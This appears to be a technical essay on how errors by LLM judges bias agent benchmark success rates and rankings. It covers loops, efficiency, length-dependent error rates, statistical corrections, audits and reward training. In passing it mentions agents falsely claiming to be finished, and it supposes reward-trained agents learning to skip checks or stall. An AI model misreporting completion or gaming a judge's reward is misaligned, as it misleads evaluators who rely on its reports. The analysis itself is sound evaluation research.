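The judge always received the full list of actions, so it had the evidence of a loop in all four cases. Adding a screenshot made it report far fewer loops, whether real or not. Mohammadi recommends measuring detections against false alarms, and by that measure the judge did best when it was given no page. It then flagged looping runs about 41 percentage points more often than other runs, compared with only 15 points when it had both a tree and a screenshot. Perhaps the judge relied less on the action log when it also had a page.

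Other models were much better than GPT-4o mini at finding loops, so its low figures don't show that judges in general overlook them. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 caught between 92% and 97% of loops, and Qwen2.5-VL caught 65% or 73%, depending on its input.

The three best models had a different problem, which is clearest on the multi-part jobs in WorkArena++. These counts, again calculated from the published figures, are for judges that received the accessibility tree:

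| Judge | WorkArena, looping runs flagged | WorkArena, other runs flagged | WorkArena++, looping runs flagged | WorkArena++, other runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19 of 22 | 8 of 42 | 268 of 272 | 45 of 76 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 of 22 | 6 of 42 | 265 of 272 | 38 of 76 |
| Llama 3.3 | 18 of 22 | 4 of 42 | 255 of 272 | 39 of 76 |

On WorkArena++, the judges caught nearly every loop but also reported one in at least half of the runs where experts saw none. On the simpler WorkArena tasks, they made this mistake in 10% to 19% of such runs. This may be because a job with several parts can require similar actions several times. If an agent has to fill in the same form for four employees, the action log will look repetitive even though every step is necessary.

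This could help explain why the GPT-4o judge rejected a much larger share of successful runs on WorkArena++ than on WorkArena. If the judge also reported nonexistent loops in many of those rejected runs, it probably mistook necessary repetition for a lack of progress. The totals don't show how often the two errors occurred in the same run, but the individual verdicts are public, so anyone could check.

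Experts found unnecessary actions that could cause side effects in 72 runs (6.5%), but the same judge, GPT-4o, reported them in about 860 (78%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported them in only about 180 runs, but it missed almost two-thirds of the cases the experts found.

### Efficiency ratings

A loop is an extreme form of waste. Sun and colleagues asked for a finer judgement of efficiency on OSReward, where people rated each successful run on three levels. The top rating is for a near-expert path with no redundant scrolling or window switching. The middle rating allows some visible trial and error, such as opening the wrong menu first. The lowest is for runs that consist mostly of repeated actions, failed attempts or long detours.

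The judges were scored on macro-recall, with the two lower levels combined. This is the average of the share of efficient runs that the judge rated as efficient and the share of inefficient runs that it rated as inefficient. A judge that gave every run the same rating would score 50%.

| Judge | Efficiency macro-recall | Successful runs accepted | Estimated macro-recall on accepted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
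| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 71.4% | 95.7% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.7% | 91.1% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.2% | 91.8% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.6% | 97.5% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.5% | 96.6% | 64% |

The last column corrects for a likely complication. A judge rates efficiency only if it accepts the run, and rejected successes appear to count as errors in the efficiency score. The evidence is in a second rating, for actions outside the user's request, where judges gave almost every run the top score. Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted 95.7% of successful runs, so giving all of them the top rating would earn it 47.9% if rejections counted as errors. It actually scored 47.6%. Dividing each efficiency score by the share of successes accepted therefore gives a rough estimate for the runs that the judge did rate. (This assumes that it rejected efficient and inefficient successes equally often, which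 may not be true.)

Even with this correction, the ratings are only moderately accurate, and the accuracy scores don't show whether judges are too generous. A judge that scores 70% might recognise 80% of the efficient runs and 60% of the inefficient ones, or the other way round. Averaged over both ratings, judges were slightly better at ranking runs than at choosing the right level, so some of their errors come from where they set the cutoffs between levels.

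The judges had the complete text of each run but only the last five screenshots, which could explain some of the wasted steps they missed. Repeated scrolling is easy to spot in an action log, but a click on the wrong menu may look reasonable unless the judge can see the screen.

A judge's failure to notice wasted steps matters only when efficiency is supposed to count. When the verdict is used to calculate an ordinary success rate, the judge is right to accept a slow but successful run. But developers may also use the verdict as a reward in training. If every accepted run gets the same reward, the agent has no incentive to remove useless steps, even when the judge notices them.

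### Rejecting successful runs because of detours

Judges can also be too hard on an inefficient run. Sun and colleagues don't say what share of all errors came from judges mistaking detours for failure, but the 86 successes in their hard set, many of them convoluted, give some idea of how judges treat messy runs. Subtracting these from the full set gives approximate figures for the other 354 successes:

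| Judge | Hard successes accepted | Other successes accepted | Hard failures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% | about 99% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70% | about 96% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | about 97% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | about 83% | 77% |

GPT-5 accepted nearly all the ordinary successes but fewer than half of the hard ones. The instruction not to fail a run for its detours is evidently not enough to make a judge accept these hard successes. Detours may not explain every rejection, however, since the final screen doesn't always clearly confirm a success.

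A more tolerant judge isn't necessarily better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted almost all the hard successes but also more than half of the hard failures. GPT-5.2 caught most of the failures because it judged all runs strictly.

On any given task, a run with detours takes more steps than a direct one, so a judge that penalises detours will tend to reject more successful runs as runs get longer. A judge that rewarded steps for their own sake would accept more of the long successful runs, but judges on AgentRewardBench accepted far fewer of them. On OSWorld, judges wrongly accepted more of the long runs. They may favour length, or they may have believed agents that falsely claimed to be finished. Researchers could test this by removing the agent's closing message from those runs, leaving the steps unchanged, and checking whether the judges still accept them.

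## What length-dependent errors do to success rates and rankings

If an agent succeeds in 10% of its runs, a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85 will mark about 22% of all its runs as successful. Evaluators can correct for this if they know the judge's error rates. The usual correction applies one pair of error rates to every agent, which can misrank agents when some produce much longer runs than others.

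### The usual correction

Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges:

1. People label a calibration set, which is a sample of outputs that the judge has also assessed.
2. The evaluator calculates the judge's sensitivity s₀ and specificity t₀ on that set.
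3. The judge assesses a new agent's runs and accepts a share p of them.
4. The evaluator converts p into an estimate of the true success rate θ.

The judge accepts a share s₀ of the successes and 1 − t₀ of the failures, so

p = θs₀ + (1 − θ)(1 − t₀)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

θ̂ = (p + t₀ − 1) / (s₀ + t₀ − 1)

The denominator is Youden's index, J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts successes and failures equally often. If s₀ and t₀ are both 0.85, J is 0.70. If the judge then accepts 53.5% of an agent's runs, the corrected rate is (0.535 + 0.85 − 1)/0.70, or 55%.

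The formula works even if the calibration set contains a different share of successes from the new agent's runs. An evaluator can therefore label one set of runs and reuse the two error rates for many agents. But Lee and colleagues point out that the error rates have to stay the same, and they list response length among the things that could change them. Their confidence intervals account for chance variation in both sets of data but not for changes in the error rates. If the error rates change, a larger calibration set narrows the interval without correcting the estimate.

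### Why it fails when run lengths differ

A judge that never learns which agent it is assessing can still treat agents differently, because their runs differ. Ameur and colleagues assume that the judge's chance of an error depends only on the features of a run and on whether it succeeded. With enough data, the corrected rate for agent a then settles at θₐ + Bₐ, where the bias is

Bₐ = [ θₐ(sₐ* − s₀) + (1 − θₐ)(t₀ − tₐ*) ] / J₀

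- θₐ is the agent's true success rate.
- sₐ* is the judge's average sensitivity on this agent's successful runs.
- tₐ* is its average specificity on this agent's failed runs.
- s₀ and t₀ are the sensitivity and specificity from the calibration set.
- J₀ is s₀ + t₀ − 1.

In a hypothetical example, a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.85 on the calibration set. The judge correctly identifies slightly more than 85% of the successes among Agent A's runs, which are short, but a far smaller share among Agent B's, which are mostly long.

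| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Sensitivity on its runs | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Specificity on its runs | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Share of runs accepted | 0.515 | 0.398 |
| Bias after correction | +0.02 | −0.20 |
| Corrected success rate | 0.52 | 0.35 |

For agent B, the bias is 0.55 × (0.60 − 0.85)/0.70, or about −0.20. B's true success rate is 5 points higher than the other agent's, but its corrected rate is 17 points lower. Its uncorrected rate is also lower, by 12 points. The correction widens that gap because it divides by 0.70.

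The agents' order reverses whenever the difference between the two biases is larger than the true gap. Here the difference is 0.22 and the true gap is 0.05. If the judge had the same sensitivity and specificity on both agents' runs, the corrected rates might still be wrong, but the agents would stay in the right order as long as the judge accepted successes more often than failures.

Long runs can also make an agent look better than it is, if they lower the judge's specificity. In the example they lower its sensitivity, as they seem to have done on AgentRewardBench. If specificity fell to 0.60 instead and sensitivity stayed at 0.85, agent B's corrected rate would be 0.71. If both fell, the errors would partly cancel.

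### How large the problem is in real data

The analysis of AgentRewardBench that Ameur and colleagues quote also tested the correction. It measured the judges' error rates on all but one of the agents and used them to correct the remaining agent's success rate. The biases ranged from −18.6 to +9.7 points, but the agents differ in more than run length.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) examined comparisons between old and new versions of an agent. It used 20 pairs of versions of a coding agent on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where a project's own tests show whether the agent's code change works. Correcting the new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version raised the error in the estimated difference between the two from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

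Li explains why a correction can do this much damage. A judge with constant error rates multiplies the difference between two versions by J, which shrinks it. If the error rates change between versions, they add a second error, δ. The correction divides by J, which undoes the shrinking but also enlarges δ to δ/J. When two versions are nearly equal, there is little shrinking to undo, so the correction mainly enlarges δ.

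Li's coding judges read only the code change, so the number of steps in a run can't have affected them directly. They were more likely to accept a failed change when it came from a more capable agent. In a separate test on customer-service tasks, one judge reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised a habit that the benchmark's own scoring ignores. Differences between agents other than run length can therefore also mislead a judge.

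Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure with answers to exam questions. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two judges' raw verdicts put Gemma about 12 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with error rates shared by both models widened the gap to 33 points for one judge and 22 for the other, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers (J of 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53). Using separate error rates for each model removed the confidently wrong result, but one resulting interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

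### Calibrating within length groups

The most direct remedy is to measure the judge's error rates separately on short and long runs, as Lee and colleagues suggest doing for short and long responses. The evaluator then corrects an agent's success rate within each length group and averages the corrected rates, weighting each by the share of the agent's runs in that group.

Suppose that agent B's 100 runs break down like this:

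| Agent B | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 30 | 70 |
| Truly successful | 25 | 30 |
| Sensitivity | 0.88 | 0.367 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| J | 0.73 | 0.217 |
| Share of runs accepted | 0.758 | 0.243 |
| Corrected success rate | 0.83 | 0.43 |

The overall rate is 0.30 × 0.83 + 0.70 × 0.43, or 0.55, which is correct.

This calculation assumes that the evaluator knows the judge's sensitivity on long runs exactly. If the estimate comes from 50 labelled long successes, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.23 to 0.50. The corrected success rate on long runs could then be anything from 27% to more than 100%, because the correction divides by J, which is only 0.217. Only 6.2% of the AgentRewardBench runs that hit their step budget succeeded, so at that rate an evaluator would have to label about 800 such runs to find 50 successes.

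Grouping runs by length alone may also not be enough, and finer groups require far more labels. In Ameur and colleagues' simulation with 48 combinations of run features, the average error in the corrected success rates was 18.8 points with 600 labels and still 7.7 points with 4,800.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that makes better use of a small number of labels. It estimates the success rate and the judge's error rates together, and keeps the error rates within a range that the labelled examples make plausible. A version that does this separately for several groups of outputs reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative tested. Shen and colleagues grouped outputs by the judge's stated confidence, so the gain might be different for groups based on length.

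The judge has to make errors at the same rate for every agent within a group, however carefully an evaluator chooses the groups. Li tested a similar assumption by comparing agents on the same task with the same outcome. It did not hold for any of the three judges of coding agents or the four judges of customer-service agents.

### Auditing a random sample

An evaluator can avoid this assumption by having people label a random sample of each agent's runs. The judge still assesses every run, and the labels show how far off its verdicts are for that agent.

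In the simplest version, the evaluator adds the average error in the sample to the judged success rate. The judge accepts 39.8% of agent B's runs. In a typical random sample, the judge would also accept 39.8%, while people would find that 55% had succeeded. Adding the 15.2-point difference to the judged rate gives 55%.

Ameur and colleagues use a more general version called augmented inverse-probability weighting:

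θ̂ = average over all runs of [ m̂ᵢ + (Rᵢ/φᵢ)(Yᵢ − m̂ᵢ) ]

Here m̂ᵢ is the predicted chance that run i succeeded, based on the judge's verdict and features such as length. Rᵢ is 1 if a person labelled the run and 0 otherwise, φᵢ is the probability that the evaluator selected it for labelling, and Yᵢ is the person's label. A run with a 10% chance of selection counts ten times if it is selected, so on average the second term cancels any error in the prediction, provided the prediction for a run doesn't use that run's own label. A poor judge then makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

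Ameur and colleagues compared the methods in 250 runs of a simulation with four agents. They gave the single correction the judge's exact average error rates, so its remaining errors came from applying the same rates to different agents.

| | Single correction | Random audit |
|---|---|---|
| Largest bias for any agent | 24.5 points | Under 0.3 points |
| Average error | 16.8 points | 2.3 points |
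| 95% intervals that contained the true rate | 1.6% | 93.9% |

The single correction never put all four agents in the right order. These results are semi-synthetic, and Ameur and colleagues say the methods still need testing on real agents with live judges. The bias reached 24.5 points under the simulated conditions, but this figure isn't an estimate of the error in any published ranking. The audits also depend on accurate human labels, which are harder to get for long runs.

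An evaluator can label more of the runs whose outcomes are hardest to predict, which may often be the long ones, but the benefit is modest. In another simulation, choosing every run with equal probability gave only about 8% more variance than the best possible choice.

Deciding in advance when to stop is more important. If an evaluator keeps checking the interval and stops once it looks decisive, an ordinary 95% interval no longer has a 95% chance of containing the true rate. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated ordinary intervals after every run, the true rate stayed inside the interval throughout in only 53.5% of simulated audits. With their wider interval, which allows for repeated checking, it stayed inside throughout in 99.5%.

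#### How many labels the judge saves

A poor judge adds little to a random audit. With 120 labels and no judge, the estimate for agent B would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Adding the judge's verdicts on a very large number of other runs would shrink that margin by only about 11%, because the verdicts are poor evidence of whether the long runs succeeded.

The saving can be even smaller for comparisons. Li found that, with 80 labelled tasks, the judges narrowed the interval for the difference between two versions by only 5%. Versions of the same agent tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so a judge has to be accurate on the few tasks where they differ. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena and found that none would give a corrected estimate more precise than one based on the same number of human labels alone.

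### Reporting ranges and sets of ranks

If nobody has labelled any long runs, the evaluator can still give a range for the success rate. Agent B succeeded on 25 short runs, and its 70 long runs could all be failures or all be successes, so its true success rate is between 25% and 95%. This range is correct but too wide to be of much use. In one of Ameur and colleagues' examples, 20% of an agent's runs had no usable labels, and the range was 44.5% to 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Applying the error rates from short runs to all of the agent's runs gave 43.1%, which is outside the range.

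Rankings can express this uncertainty too. Instead of a single rank, each agent gets every rank that the evidence allows:

lowest rank number = 1 + the number of agents shown to be better

highest rank number = K − the number of agents shown to be worse

K is the number of agents. In a group of five, an agent that is clearly worse than one other and clearly better than two could rank second or third. Agents A and B would each be ranked "first or second" because A's 50% lies within B's range of 25% to 95%.

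Even with a random audit, close agents will often share ranks. An evaluator relying on labels alone would need about 760 labelled runs each of A and B before a five-point gap exceeded the margin of error. Pairing the agents' runs by task could reduce this number. Tasks that resemble one another, for example because they come from the same software project, provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated tasks. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good agents on 400 tasks from 40 projects. When they treated the tasks as unrelated, they wrongly separated at least two of the agents in 18.8% of the simulations, compared with 3.5% when they took the projects into account.

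### Why a majority vote doesn't remove the bias

Using a majority vote among several judges to reduce these errors can widen the gap between short and long runs, because voting makes the more likely verdict even more likely. Suppose a judge has an 88% chance of recognising any short success and a 37% chance of recognising any long one. If the evaluator takes the majority of three independent verdicts from that judge, those chances become 96% and 31%.

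Using different judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges miss the same 63% of long successes, a majority vote will miss them too. On AgentRewardBench, judges tended to make errors on the same runs. The tests on phone agents below suggest that varying the model matters more than varying the method. When five judging methods used GPT-5-mini, at least four were wrong on each of 48 runs. When they used Qwen2.5-VL, at least four were wrong on each of 78 runs. Only 22 runs were in both sets.

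In principle, researchers can also estimate the accuracy of each of three judges without human labels, using the pattern of agreement between them. This works if the judges' errors are unrelated among runs with the same true outcome. If they share errors, the calculation counts some of their agreement as accuracy. As Ameur and colleagues made simulated judges share more errors, the method's average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points. Auditing 10% of the runs kept it below 1 point.

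### Judge errors and rankings of phone agents

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MobileJudgeBench, which shows how much the choice of judge affects real rankings. The benchmark contains 931 human-labeled runs by four agents on Android phones, with tasks from six existing benchmarks. Wang and colleagues combined six judging methods with five models to test 30 judges. The judges' accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%.

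Each agent on each benchmark counts as one entry, giving 24 entries to rank. Some judges placed an entry as many as 13 places away from its rank under the human labels. The table shows four of the judges, with specificity calculated from the published scores. Three use methods from existing phone benchmarks (SPA-Bench, A3 and AndroidArena), and the fourth is a simple design that reads up to 48 screenshots.

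| Judge | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Rank correlation with human labels | Average error in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-Bench method, Qwen2.5-VL | 80.1% | 98.2% | about 60% | 0.92 | 17.3 points |
| A3 sub-goal method, Qwen2.5-VL | 80.0% | 82.1% | about 78% | 0.83 | 8.6 points |
| AndroidArena method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.0% | 66.9% | about 93% | 0.69 | 14.8 points |
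| Simple design, Gemini 3 Flash | 90.9% | 96.3% | about 85% | 0.97 | 6.4 points |

The first three judges are about equally accurate but affect success rates and rankings very differently. The first accepts about 40% of failures, so its success rates are far too high, but it ranks the entries well. This is possible if a judge is too lenient with every agent to a similar degree. The second gives much more accurate success rates but a worse ranking.

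Across the 30 judges, those with higher F1 scores ranked the entries better (a correlation of 0.90), but precision was uncorrelated with ranking quality (0.00). The AndroidArena judge in the table had a precision of 91.1% but produced the worst ranking, because it missed a third of the successes. Choosing a judge for its precision makes sense when selecting training data, but that judge may be poor at comparing agents.

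The high correlations slightly overstate how well the judges rank agents, because the entries' true success rates range from 14% to 89%, and agents that far apart are much easier to rank than two close competitors. Only 12 of the 931 runs contain more than 48 screenshots, so although MobileJudgeBench shows that judges' errors can change rankings, it provides very little evidence about the errors they would make on runs of a hundred steps.

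### Effects on training

In reinforcement learning, a developer has an agent attempt tasks repeatedly and adjusts its model to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. If a judge decides the reward, its mistakes become part of what the agent learns. Wang and colleagues trained a small phone agent, UI-TARS-7B, on easy tasks from AndroidWorld, with a reward from either a program or one of three judges. They then measured success on all 116 AndroidWorld tasks with the program:

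| Source of the reward | Accuracy against human labels | Best success rate | Success rate at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 94.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini judge | 92.2% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 judge | 88.8% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL judge | 88.8% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

Agents trained with more accurate rewards performed better, though the comparison has only four data points. The program's result is best read as an upper limit, because the same program also scored the final agents. The computing time Wang and colleagues report suggests that they trained only once with each reward, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

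The last two judges are equally accurate, but GPT-5.2 mistakes fewer failures for successes. The agent trained with it had a slightly higher peak performance, which would fit the idea that rewarding failures does more harm than missing successes. However, the two agents performed equally well by the end of training, and Wang and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive.

Agents could take at most 20 steps in this experiment, so it doesn't test errors that grow with run length. At the invented error rates for agent B, the judge would reward 88% of short successes, 37% of long successes and 15% of failures. Training would still favour long successes over failures, but much less strongly than it favours short successes. An agent might learn to skip useful checks or stop early, even though nobody had asked it to be quick. If the judge instead accepted long failures more often than short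 ones, the agent might learn to keep working without making progress.

### What an evaluation report should state

Fiedler recommends that reports say whether success rates are corrected, which outputs the error rates came from, and how sensitivity and specificity differ between the systems under comparison, with confidence intervals. For agents, a report also needs some information about run length:

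- the distribution of run lengths for each agent, the step budget and the share of runs that reached it
- what the judge received from a long run, including any limit on screenshots or text
- the share of runs that the judge accepted in each length group, before any correction
- the judge's sensitivity and specificity in each group, with the number of labelled successes and failures behind them
- how the success rate treats runs that the judge couldn't decide

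The number of labelled successes is easy to leave out, but it limits how precisely sensitivity can be estimated. On long runs, a specificity of 0.95 may come from hundreds of labelled failures, while the sensitivity reported next to it comes from only eight successes.

An evaluator who can't run an audit can still report run lengths alongside the judged success rates. If one agent's runs typically take 10 steps and another's take 80, the evaluator shouldn't rank one above the other on the judge's verdicts alone unless the gap in success rates is larger than the judge's errors could plausibly explain.
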